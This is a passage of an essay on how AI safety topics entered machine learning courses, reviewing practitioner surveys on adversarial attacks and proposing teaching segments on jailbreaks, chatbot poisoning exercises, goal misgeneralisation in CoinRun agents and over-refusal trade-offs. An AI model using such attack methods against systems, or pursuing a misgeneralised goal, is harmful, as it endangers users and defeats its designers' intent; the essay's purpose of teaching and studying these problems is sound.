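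This comparison suggests that precision isn't enough to get a topic adopted, but it doesn't prove that the exercise made the difference. Certified defences for deep networks are also newer than FGSM and need more probability theory or optimisation, so a general course would have had less time for them anyway.

### Distribution shift had the tools but no picture

Distribution shift is a better comparison because the mathematics is easy. Correcting for label shift takes two steps once the student has a confusion matrix `C` and the average prediction `mu` on new data:

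```
p_new = solve(C, mu)
weights = p_new / p_train
```

This is about as long as FGSM and needs no gradient. The older correction for covariate shift needs only a second classifier. Precise definitions of covariate shift have existed since 2000, and a free textbook has covered the subject since about 2019. By most of the explanations in the table, distribution shift should have entered deep learning courses at least as early as adversarial examples.

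Exercises on distribution shift are harder to set up than exercises on adversarial attacks. A student can attack a trained network with one photograph, but to study a shift they need someone to supply a second dataset that differs from the first in a known way. The result is usually a corrected percentage. The distribution shift exercise in Dive into Deep Learning came without code. Label shift correction for deep networks dates only from 2018, so Stanford's first course couldn't have included it.

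Some of the people who taught distribution shift in most detail, such as Smola and Lipton, had done research on it. Goodfellow, who gave guest lectures on adversarial examples, had also researched his topic. Expertise seems to explain why a topic got a full session better than why it first appeared in a course, since Li and Karpathy were not among the researchers who had discovered or explained adversarial examples.

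Lecturers can teach either topic without taking a moral position, so this cannot explain why one entered courses before the other. Testing whether it made both easier to adopt would require comparing them with a technical topic that is morally contested.

### Fairness has definitions but no agreed answer

Fairness in machine learning has formulas, public datasets and scores, but teachers who cover it must also choose between values. Suppose an employer uses a model to screen 100 applicants from each of two groups, and in both groups the model passes 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones.

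| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and passed | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and passed | 10 | 16 |
| Share of passed applicants who are qualified | 80% | 50% |

The model gives qualified people in both groups the same chance of passing, which is one kind of fairness. It is unfair in another sense, because a pass is less reliable for group B and the employer may therefore distrust those candidates. When the groups have different shares of qualified people, no imperfect model of this kind can equalise the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the reliability of a pass. Students can calculate every number in the table, but they can't work out from those numbers which kind of fairness to prefer.

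Harvard taught conflicts of this kind in its machine learning course. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes a pilot that added ethics to 14 computer science courses over three semesters. Philosophers worked with each course's teachers to prepare one or two sessions and an assignment. The paper reports that computer scientists worried about being unfamiliar with ethics and were "reluctant to discuss ethical issues with students". Some students also struggled with problems that had no single correct answer.

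This is the most direct evidence that value judgements are a barrier, because it comes from people who ran such a programme and had no reason to exaggerate its difficulties. But the same pilot shows that the barrier can be overcome. In every course surveyed, at least 80% of the students who responded found the ethics session interesting. The programme needed a trained philosopher, who could cover three or four courses a term, whereas a teacher could add fooling images to a vision lecture without such help.

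Adversarial examples also involve value judgements. Someone has to decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness, and that depends on who gets hurt by each kind of mistake. Students can skip this decision if they only have to produce one image that fools a model. A teacher who wanted to include the decision would face some of the same difficulties as the Harvard staff.

### A course that had to look technical

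*Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (Lucic, Bleeker and colleagues, 2021) describes a mandatory course for about 150 students a year in the University of Amsterdam's master's programme in AI. Students had asked the university for a course on responsible AI, but its designers still wanted to keep it from feeling like a "distraction from the real material", a phrase they took from an earlier paper on teaching responsible data science.

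The teachers therefore built the course around code. Groups of three or four students spent a month, with no other courses, re-implementing a published algorithm and checking whether they could reproduce the paper's results. The teachers chose 10 to 15 papers in advance. Each paper had to have at least one public dataset, experiments that would run on a single graphics processor, and a workload that a group could finish within the month. In the course's second year, the students produced 9 of the 23 reports accepted by an international reproducibility challenge.

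The selection rules are direct evidence that teachers choose material partly by whether students can run it. FGSM easily meets them all, since MNIST is public and attacking a model trained on it takes minutes. Lucic and colleagues put fairness in a separate course because they were adding to an existing programme. They note that integrating ethics into every course is rare and hard to organise, partly because few staff are qualified to teach it. The rules don't show that fairness was too controversial for an ordinary course.

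### Model monitoring is wanted but seldom taught

If a topic only had to be free of moral controversy to be easy to adopt, teachers would have no trouble adding model monitoring, which means checking whether a deployed model still works. Monitoring is the part of distribution shift that Huyen taught at Stanford. Hendrycks and colleagues, who define monitoring more broadly, count it as a safety problem.

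Kahani and Jaskolka (2026), in *Teaching Machine Learning to Software Engineers*, surveyed instructors in 2025 and analysed 36 valid responses from 36 universities. Fewer than a quarter of the instructors said their required courses covered model monitoring and debugging to the expected depth, but at least half either covered it or thought they should. The same was true of quality attributes specific to machine learning, which include robustness, fairness and explainability. Ethical and regulatory compliance had more coverage than model monitoring, at between a quarter and a half. If value judgements were the main obstacle, one would expect compliance to have less coverage than monitoring.

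The survey also asked about barriers. Some instructors wrote that their departments lacked people who knew both machine learning and software engineering, and that teaching materials were scarce. Several said their programmes were already overloaded, so a new topic would displace an old one. Others mentioned slow approval processes and a shortage of computing power. Kahani and Jaskolka grouped these answers by theme without counting them, so their results don't show which barrier was most common.

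Adversarial examples were easy to add at Stanford because they took part of one lecture, used code that students were already writing, and needed no new department or approval. By contrast, teaching model monitoring requires a running service and data that change over weeks. It is also partly a software engineering topic, and fewer students have that background. Between a quarter and a half of the instructors in the survey said that their required courses covered back-propagation, which every deep learning course teaches.

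The survey covers required courses for software engineers, and the instructors volunteered through social media, so they were probably more interested in machine learning than most instructors. Its findings may not apply to deep learning courses, but they show that instructors can leave out a topic even when they want it taught and have no moral objection to it.

### Would a language course have chosen the same topic?

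Luck is another possible explanation, and the hardest to test. Stanford's first deep learning class was about vision, where an attacker can change every pixel by an invisible amount. In text, the smallest possible change replaces a character or a word, which readers may notice. If the most widely copied course of 2015 had been about language, its teachers might have had no easy demonstration of adversarial examples.

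Attacks on text do use similar mathematics. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, e. One attack, HotFlip, estimates how much the loss J would rise if a new word replaced an old one:

(e_new − e_old) · ∇J

∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers that represent the old word. If that gradient is (2, −1) and the old word is at (0, 1), switching to a word at (1, 1) should raise the loss by 2, while switching to one at (0, 3) should lower it by 2. The attacker tries the first, although the word that raises the loss most may make the sentence meaningless.

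Fang, Puerto and Gurevych (2023), in *UKP-SQuARE*, used such attacks in a master's course on language processing. They built an online tool that lets students alter a question or a passage and watch the model's answer change. In one example, replacing a full stop with a single word changed the answer. They say they teach attacks because policymakers were preparing rules on how well AI systems must resist them, and because the need to study examples makes the topic "especially practical". The second reason is the clearest support from teachers for the exercise explanation, although it comes from people presenting their own tool.

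About two thirds of the seven students who answered a survey thought Fang and colleagues' platform helped them learn about explanations and attacks. They estimated that their homework would have taken more than 8 hours without it, instead of 2 to 5. The homework also included training and comparing models, so these figures don't measure how long an attack on text takes. Stanford's students in 2016 needed no dedicated platform, only a trained network and a few lines of their own code.

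The exercise explanation and the luck explanation are therefore hard to separate, since the exercise was easy partly because the course was about images. Courses that reused Stanford's slides don't help separate them, because their teachers didn't make the original choice. The best-supported account is that Stanford's teachers had just explained the pixel gradient and could use it to show something surprising, and that copying explains much of the later adoption. The first part is an inference from the order of their slides, and a few interviews with the people who taught the early courses could confirm or refute it.

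## What the teaching has changed among practitioners

Courses have taught adversarial examples for more than a decade, and distribution shift for nearly as long, but teaching them doesn't guarantee any effect on the systems that former students build. Teaching could affect former students in three ways. They might recognise either problem when someone describes it. They might have a usable skill, such as running PGD against their own models or estimating how far new data have shifted. Or they might make a different decision about a real system, such as delaying the release of a medical imaging model until it has passed a test on another hospital's images.

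Several research groups have surveyed or interviewed machine learning practitioners, but none followed students from a particular lecture into a job. The groups asked about adversarial machine learning, which covers adversarial examples as well as poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and attacks that copy a model or extract information about its training data.

### How many practitioners recognise an attack

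Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed 83 practitioners online between July and October 2020 for *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*. They named four attacks, including poisoning and evasion (the security term for using adversarial examples), and briefly explained each so that people could recognise an attack they knew by another name. In general, more than half of the practitioners had heard of such attacks, but 24% had never heard of any of the four.

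Only 25 of the 83 practitioners said they had learned about the security and privacy of machine learning at university. More had learned from practice (61) or from studying on their own (56). Boenisch and colleagues also scored each person's awareness, based on familiarity with attacks and defences, and found no sign that the score depended on the level of their degree.

This result is weak evidence about lectures, because the level of a degree doesn't show what it covered. A Berkeley undergraduate may have had a whole lecture on adversarial examples, which someone with a doctorate in statistics may never have seen. Comparing the 25 who had learned about the subject at university with the other 58 would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. Many people had also used several sources, which would make any difference hard to interpret.

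*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a larger survey of 139 practitioners, found a similar gap. While 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, only 28.7% reported knowledge of adversarial machine learning. The true gap may be wider, since the researchers recruited partly through an online community for users of a robustness toolbox, and some people declined to take part because they felt they knew too little. Practitioners who knew about adversarial machine learning were more concerned about individual attacks, perhaps because learning about attacks worried them, or perhaps because they were already worried and so studied attacks.

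For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues avoided some selection bias by recruiting 21 data scientists and engineers on a freelancing website without mentioning security. Nearly half did not know about adversarial machine learning. Some confused it with generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other to produce realistic data. Only three had encountered the subject in a university course, and none had in an online course.

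### Twelve professionals and six tests

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, come closest to asking whether education makes a difference. They surveyed 12 professionals, recruited at a conference for women in cybersecurity and through their university's alumni message board. They concluded that concern about attacks on models is associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning.

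The paper gives 0.017 for security and 0.101 for machine learning, and treats values below 0.05 as significant. But according to its questionnaire, these numbers are for years of experience, and the numbers for education are 0.035 and 0.056. The tables also show how relevant people thought security was to machine learning, not how concerned they were about attacks.

A more serious problem is that, in place of each p-value, Kakkad and colleagues reported only the probability of the observed table. In Fisher's exact test, which the paper uses, the p-value is the total probability of all tables that have the same row and column totals and are no more likely than the observed one. When 12 people are spread over many cells, any single table is improbable, even one with no pattern. The full test gives a p-value of 0.80 for experience in security and 1.0 for experience in machine learning.

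The answers for education are easier to check by hand:

| | Security is extremely relevant | Moderately relevant | Relevant, but with no interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education in security (7 people) | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| No education in security (5) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Education in machine learning (4) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| No education in machine learning (8) | 1 | 6 | 1 |

There are 792 ways to choose which 7 of the 12 people have an education in security, and 28 of them produce the first two rows, which gives the reported 28/792 = 0.035. Another 29 ways produce less likely tables, so the p-value is 57/792 = 0.072. The same calculation for education in machine learning gives almost the same result, 0.067. Neither is significant at the usual 5% level.

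The answers don't lean towards security education either. Only one of the seven people with that education called security extremely relevant, compared with three of the four with an education in machine learning. The sample is tiny, and the paper's appendix labels the last two rows with a different question number, so this is weak evidence that machine learning courses work and even weaker evidence that they fail.

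A sample of this size would usually miss even a very large effect. Suppose machine learning education doubled the share of people who call security extremely relevant, from 40% to 80%. A survey of four people with that education and eight without would find a significant difference only about 5% of the time. Researchers would need nearly 30 people in each group to find one 80% of the time.

Running several tests creates the opposite risk, a false positive. Kakkad and colleagues tested six kinds of background without correcting for the number of tests. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 could be as high as 26%. A common correction would require a p-value below 0.05/6, or about 0.008. The paper's smallest value, 0.001 for education in privacy, meets that threshold only because it was miscalculated. The paper's own formula gives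 0.18, and the full test gives about 0.73.

This survey asked people whether they had an education in machine learning, but not whether that education had covered attacks. Even a large and correctly analysed version therefore could not show whether lectures on attacks work.

### Fifteen students and a bakery chatbot

Kakkad and colleagues also tested students directly, using capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player manipulates a computer system to reveal hidden text called the flag. They paid 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University $50 each for an hour-long session with two 15-minute exercises. Ten of the students specialised in information security and two in artificial intelligence.

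In the first exercise, the students typed sentences to train a text classifier until it was more than 80% confident on test sentences from six product categories. Twelve of the 15 succeeded. The exercise taught them that users can change a model that learns from their input, but it did not require them to attack one.

In the second exercise, students tried to poison a bakery's chatbot by feeding it misleading sentences until it mistook one kind of cookie for another product. Nobody succeeded, although about half thought 15 minutes was enough time. With no successes in 15 attempts, the success rate among similar students could still be as high as 18%.

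The students answered the same questions about their attitudes before and after the exercises. Afterwards, more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security, and more thought that capture-the-flag exercises were a good way to learn about machine learning. Their interest in machine learning stayed the same, and they were slightly less positive about using such exercises to learn security. There was no comparison group, and some students may have given the answers they thought the researchers hoped for. The study doesn't show that the students became better at attacking or defending a model.

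Coursework is better evidence of skill. The Stanford students who completed the 2016 assignment on fooling images could carry out at least a simple attack when given the surrounding code. But the assignment doesn't show whether they could still do it at work three years later.

Mink and colleagues provide a little evidence about what people remember. The three practitioners who had encountered adversarial machine learning at university could each name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence concretely. Two had taken courses based heavily on research papers, and the third had heard about the subject in two or three lectures on data privacy. Three people are too few to generalise from, but the gap is what one would expect from lectures like Levine's at Berkeley in 2021, which spent much more time on attacks than on defences.

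Another engineer in the same study worked for a company that let outsiders query its models, but thought an attacker would need access to the company's internal systems to use adversarial examples. Queries from outside can be enough, as the 2013 attack on PDF detectors had shown. The engineer had heard of the threat but didn't know enough about when it applied to assess the risk.

The same engineer's team did watch for distribution shift, by comparing its current data with data from a month earlier. Other practitioners waited for clients to report errors, and several did not monitor their models at all. Mink and colleagues were studying attacks, so they did not ask how practitioners had learned to detect a shift. The effect of teaching distribution shift is therefore almost unexamined, even though shifts are a more common problem than attacks for many companies.

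### Decisions about real systems

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a study of how organisations handled attacks. They deliberately left out distribution shift. Only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about protection, 22 said they did not have the right tools. One security analyst, whose main worries were phishing and malware, said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

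Many security analysts also expected the algorithms in TensorFlow and PyTorch to be secure already. Running the FGSM notebooks in the libraries' official tutorials would correct that belief in a few minutes. But that would not have solved the staffing shortage, since only six organisations were ready to assign anyone to the problem.

Mink and colleagues found much the same three years later. Only one of their 21 practitioners had ever put a defence in place, and lack of knowledge was far from the only obstacle. In many companies nobody was responsible for protecting models, and the people who built them rarely worked with the security team. Projects had short deadlines, and one practitioner estimated that a company would need three or four specialists, at a cost of millions of dollars a year. Another, who made forecasts for government finance, said that a bank would not accept a less accurate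 model, because errors cost it money.

Learning about the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy in a lecture doesn't give a former student the authority or the budget to act on it. The one practitioner who remembered a project in which attacks were an explicit concern worked in defence, where attackers are a routine problem. Grosse and colleagues found a similar pattern among organisations, where the number of defences depended on whether an organisation had been exposed to attacks or expected to become a target.

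Counting defences can also make good decisions look like ignorance. When practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues called an attack irrelevant, it was often because the way they used their model made the attack infeasible. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a former student might rightly choose a network trained without it for a system that nobody has a reason to attack. A survey would then count that model as undefended. To measure how teaching affects decisions, researchers would have to ask whether people had considered the risk and why they had accepted it.

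### People who trained before the lectures existed

In defense of the lectures, many of these practitioners may have finished their studies too early to attend one. The median year of birth in the survey by Grosse and colleagues was 1986. Someone born that year who completed a master's degree at 24 left university in 2010, five years before Stanford first taught adversarial examples. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), an interview study, had a similar sample. Twelve of its 14 participants had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning, but their average age was 34, so most probably did so before 2015. Boenisch and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for their own results, noting that universities had only recently begun to offer such courses.

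The reply is less convincing for the people Mink and colleagues interviewed. They were aged 23 to 37, and 12 of the 21 had worked in the field for three years or less. Most of those 12 probably started in 2018 or later, when some well-known courses already covered adversarial examples. Yet only three of the 21 had encountered the subject at university. Some had no technical degree, however, and others may have taken courses that left it out.

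In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, more than half of the practitioners had only one to three years of experience with machine learning, and awareness was higher among people with more experience. If recent lectures had a large effect, one might expect newcomers to know at least as much as their older colleagues. But people also learn about attacks at work, which could hide a benefit from the lectures.

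Researchers could separate the effect of teaching from that of experience by comparing equally experienced people who took the same course in different years, some with a lecture on attacks and some without. Stanford's CS231n may allow such a comparison. If the 2024 lecture covered adversarial examples as scheduled, researchers could give students from 2024 and 2026 the same test two years after each class. The test could, for example, ask them to find the flaw in a defence that its designers had tested only with FGSM.

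## What the case suggests for teaching other alignment topics

Adversarial examples probably owed their place in courses to a familiar calculation and a quick exercise, and later to an agreed score. Four other alignment topics have some of the same advantages:

- Goal misgeneralisation happens when a trained system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.
- Interpretability research on language models tries to explain how a model's internal calculations produce its answers.
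- Jailbreak resistance is a language model's ability to withstand jailbreaks, which are inputs that get it to do something its developer trained it to refuse.
- Scalable oversight means supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check, for example because the systems are more capable than they are.

| | Precise definition | Score | Cheap exercise | Lecture to join | Findings that will outlast a term |
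|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralisation | Yes, but hard to apply outside small environments | How often the agent misses the intended goal, against a baseline | Yes, in a toy version | Distribution shift | Yes |
| Interpretability of language models | No single one | None agreed | Yes, for gradient maps | Visualisation | Gradient maps yes, newer methods unclear |
| Jailbreak resistance | Partly, since people must agree on what is harmful | Yes, but it takes two | Yes, with stored answers | Adversarial examples | General pattern yes, particular attacks no |
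| Scalable oversight | No, it is very broad | Disputed | No, it needs many human judges | Learning from human feedback, if the course covers it | Unclear |

The entries are judgements, and a teacher could reasonably dispute several of them.

### Jailbreaks beside adversarial examples

Some electives already teach jailbreaks as a continuation of adversarial robustness. The tentative schedule for the University of Pennsylvania's *CIS 4270/5270* (2026), a course on trustworthy machine learning, has lectures on adversarial robustness, robust training and formal verification, then "Jailbreaking LLMs" on 4 February, and covariate shift and label shift the week after. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's seminar *CSCI 6962/4180 Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) covers five areas, including attacks, robustness and the alignment of language models. UC San Diego has a separate course on safety, *DSC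 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025), with eight homework assignments. These specialized courses show that teachers see the connection, but not that general deep learning courses have room for it.

An attacker looks for an input that makes a trained model misbehave, whether the model labels images or answers requests. An altered photograph of a panda still has a correct label, but someone has to judge whether an answer to a request is harmful. Scoring a model that answers requests is also harder, because a model that refuses everything gets 100% on the obvious measure, the share of harmful requests refused.

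A fair test therefore also measures the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models with better scores for refusing harmful requests tended to have worse scores for over-refusal. Their findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, so this pattern will probably last longer than any particular attack.

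Students can work with both scores without attacking a model. A teacher could hand out two models' stored answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, with each answer already marked as a refusal or not. If model A refuses 95 of the harmful requests and 30 of the harmless ones, and model B refuses 85 and 5, students have to decide which model they would release, and for whom.

The same flaw turns up in other safety tests. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of an AI agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has precision π and recall 1, which gives

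F1 = 2π/(1 + π)

In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The program would score only 0.5 if its accuracy on safe records were averaged with its accuracy on unsafe ones. Students could work this out in a few minutes without running a language model.

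The choice of grader also matters. Desai and colleagues studied benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that two benchmarks ranked models more similarly if a language model graded the answers to both. Having this grading method in common predicted agreement better than whether the benchmarks were supposed to measure the same thing.

### Interpretability without a score, oversight without an exercise

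*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of safety benchmarks, left out transparency because it had no well-established benchmarks. Courses can still teach interpretability, since saliency maps became course content without a benchmark score. The gradient calculation behind these maps also works on text, where it shows which words affect the answer most.

Students still can't tell whether a map is right, but a teacher can get around this by deciding in advance what the map should show. If one harmless word reliably predicts the label throughout the training data, a small classifier will probably learn to rely on it. Students can confirm this by deleting the word, then check whether the map highlights it. This would cover only a small part of interpretability research, but students would learn to test an explanation before believing it.

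Scalable oversight is much harder to fit into a course. Researchers have studied it with QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. A class could imitate their experiments by having students judge answers about a story they haven't read, half with help from an AI system and half without. With 15 judges in each group and accuracy around 60%, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so a method that improved accuracy by 10 points would usually be indistinguishable from chance.

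### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralisation has the best combination of advantages, and its standard example comes from a video game. In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts on the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin on the far right, which is the only source of reward.

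In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end, but generally ignored the coin. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour the goal the designers intended.

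An agent that keeps running right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the raw success rate is misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, but a policy that just moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.5%. With so many levels, that gap is too large to be chance, but Armstrong and colleagues thought the trained agent was probably just better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped against the end wall forever, with the coin in view behind it.

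Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their company's remedy, so they had an interest in the ordinary agent doing badly. But Langosco and colleagues had also compared their agents with one that treats the coin as invisible. Their agents missed the coin less often than that baseline, though they still mostly ran past it.

More varied training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, and the agents became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. A lecturer can connect this to importance weighting, which also fails when the training data has no examples of the new situation. Mazes required more variation. An agent used to finding cheese in the top right corner kept using location as a guide until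 the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to find lines or yellow things. The training data fits both goals, because every line in training was yellow.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as low reward in the new setting combined with behaviour that looks goal-directed. To test for the second part, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ through an environment. One averages over the goals R that an agent might have, and the other over fixed rules d for choosing actions:

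p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) p(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) p(d)

The behaviour counts as goal-directed if the first number is larger. In a small grid, this test gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent was goal-directed when it walked to where the goal used to be, and about 7% for one that got stuck after the researchers moved its starting point. The sums quickly become impossible to compute in larger environments, so a lecturer would teach the idea but count missed coins instead of computing the test.

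The topic adds to a lecture on distribution shift the distinction between losing a skill and keeping it but using it for the wrong goal. This distinction matters for safety because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do far more damage than a clumsy agent that causes accidents.

The experiment also shows that saliency maps can be misleading. The CoinRun agent has one part that chooses actions and another, the "critic", that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues mapped what affected the critic's estimate, and the map highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. They then made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it ran through and kept going right. Anyone who had used the map to explain the agent's behavior would have wrongly concluded that it was heading for the wall.

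### A 30-minute segment

Training a CoinRun agent takes too long for a class. Armstrong and colleagues trained theirs on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. A lecturer could show recordings instead and let students reproduce the effect with logistic regression.

A hypothetical walker in a corridor has two inputs. The first is s when a coin is to the right and −s when it is to the left, where a larger s means a more conspicuous coin. The second is always 1. The walker goes right when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. In training, the coin is always to the right, and going right is always correct.

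```
x = [s, 1]
w = [0, 0]
repeat 1000 times:
    w = w + rate * sigmoid(-dot(w, x)) * x
print(dot(w, [s, 1]))     # coin to the right
print(dot(w, [-s, 1]))    # coin to the left
```

Every update adds a multiple of (s, 1) to the weights, so they end up as c × (s, 1) for some positive number c. The two scores are then

coin to the right: c(1 + s²)

coin to the left: c(1 − s²)

| Conspicuousness s | Score, coin to the right | Score, coin to the left | With the coin on the left, the walker goes |
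|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25c | 0.75c | Right, away from the coin |
| 2 | 5c | −3c | Left, to the coin |

Both walkers perform perfectly in training. But if the walker with s = 0.5 goes right with 99% probability when the coin is ahead, it still goes right with 94% probability when the coin is behind. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn whichever goal is easier to learn, and students can illustrate this by changing one number and getting a different goal. If they then add a few examples with the coin behind and train for enough steps, the walker with s = 0.5 will go toward the coin in both cases.

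| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Show an agent in training and ask what it will do when the coin moves |
| 5–10 | Show the test, then give the 59.1% and ask what to compare it with |
| 10–20 | Run the corridor exercise |
| 20–25 | Describe the yellow gem and the red line, and ask which choice was right |
| 25–30 | Discuss why a skilled agent with the wrong goal is more dangerous than a clumsy one, and how anyone could find out before using it |

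The timings are guesses. The walker in the exercise learns from correct answers instead of rewards and has no skill beyond choosing a direction, so the recordings have to show an agent that was trained with rewards and has other skills. Students who want to go further can use the code that Langosco and colleagues published, perhaps for a final project.

### Do the easy topics need a safety framing?

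This approach calls for some care because the topics that fit it most easily may be the ones that least need to be taught as safety topics. Companies already want more capable models, so if a problem shrinks whenever models improve, people will work on it without hearing a safety argument.

Ren and colleagues tested which safety benchmarks are like this. For language models, they combined scores on 12 tests of general ability into a single capability score, using the weighted combination that varied most across models (the first principal component). For image classifiers, they used ordinary ImageNet accuracy. They calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety score, and found that about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability.

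| Topic | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | ImageNet under PGD, ε = 8/255 | −0.42 |
| Distribution shift | ImageNet-A, unaltered photographs that are hard for image classifiers | 0.98 |
| Jailbreaks | Three collections of jailbreaks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 0.78 |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 0.89 |

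For comparison, the average correlation between two tests of general ability was 0.68.

These figures mostly count against the objection. Adversarial examples and jailbreaks are easy to add to a course, and more capable models were no more robust to them. Oversight is hard to add, and scores on its usual datasets correlate closely with capability. Distribution shift is the one topic that fits the objection, at least when measured with ImageNet-A. Ren and colleagues did not test goal misgeneralisation.

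Two of the figures need qualifying. The PGD result comes from 63 adversarially trained networks, and adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat, so the negative correlation may partly reflect which networks were sampled. The oversight figures measure how well models answer the questions themselves, but oversight methods are meant to help a weaker judge, so the judge's improvement would be a better measure. If a judge is right 60% of the time alone and 75% with the method, the method adds 15 points, whatever the model scores. Ren and colleagues argue that much of the research has in practice pursued higher accuracy on such questions. That is a fair complaint about the research, but it doesn't show that oversight itself is just capability.

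A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the paper by its authors, raised a broader problem. Newer models are more capable, but they have probably also had more safety training, so capability and safety can rise together without one causing the other. Suppose three older models had no safety training and three newer, more capable ones did. Within each group, more capable models are less safe, but every newer model is safer than every older one. The rank correlation between capability and safety across all six is still +0.54.

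One of the paper's authors replied that the correlations don't show any intrinsic connection and may not hold for future models, but called them a practical starting point and thought they made most sense among models trained with the same techniques. That is a substantial concession, since developers keep changing how they train models. Correlations from small samples can also be unreliable. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety scores across seven models, but +0.02 across 18.

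Part of the result has still held up on newer data. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other, though refusal and over-refusal were exceptions. Teachers can reasonably consider these correlations among other factors when choosing topics, but a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark measures anything worthwhile.

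### Teaching the technique without the reason

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that students may learn a technique without learning why it matters for safety, as readers of the 2016 textbook could with adversarial training. A student could do the corridor exercise and remember it only as a curiosity about logistic regression.

*Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, which presents a course from the Center for AI Safety, argues that most existing material assumes a reader who is unusually open to the idea that AI threatens human survival. The course's designers wanted to bring in more machine learning researchers, so they did not want to rely on that assumption. They gave the course the format of an ordinary university course, with lectures, readings and programming assignments, including one on adversarial robustness.

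There is a little evidence that technical introductions to AI safety appeal to researchers. Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory safety readings to 28 randomly selected authors from three major machine learning conferences, who preferred the readings written for a machine learning audience. Those readings tended to be more technical and less philosophical. But people can enjoy a technical paper without going on to work on its subject, and some may prefer it because it gives them nothing new to worry about.

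*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, a review by an engineer in the oil and gas industry, especially praises the course's use of ideas from engineering safety. The engineer had never worked in machine learning, though, so the review is weak evidence of how the researchers the course was meant to attract would respond to it.

The course gives the reason for this work in its last section, which is about existential risk, and a final assignment asks students to evaluate the arguments for themselves. The technical framing is a way to lead researchers to those arguments. A teacher who borrowed only the lecture and assignment on adversarial robustness would leave out that section. The course also excludes research areas that don't yet involve machine learning experiments, so a student could conclude that the only problems are those with good exercises.

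A general deep learning course has no final section on risk, so the lecture that teaches a technique also has to explain why it matters. In the CoinRun segment, that explanation takes five of the 30 minutes, and a teacher who is short of time would do better to cut the yellow gem example than the explanation.
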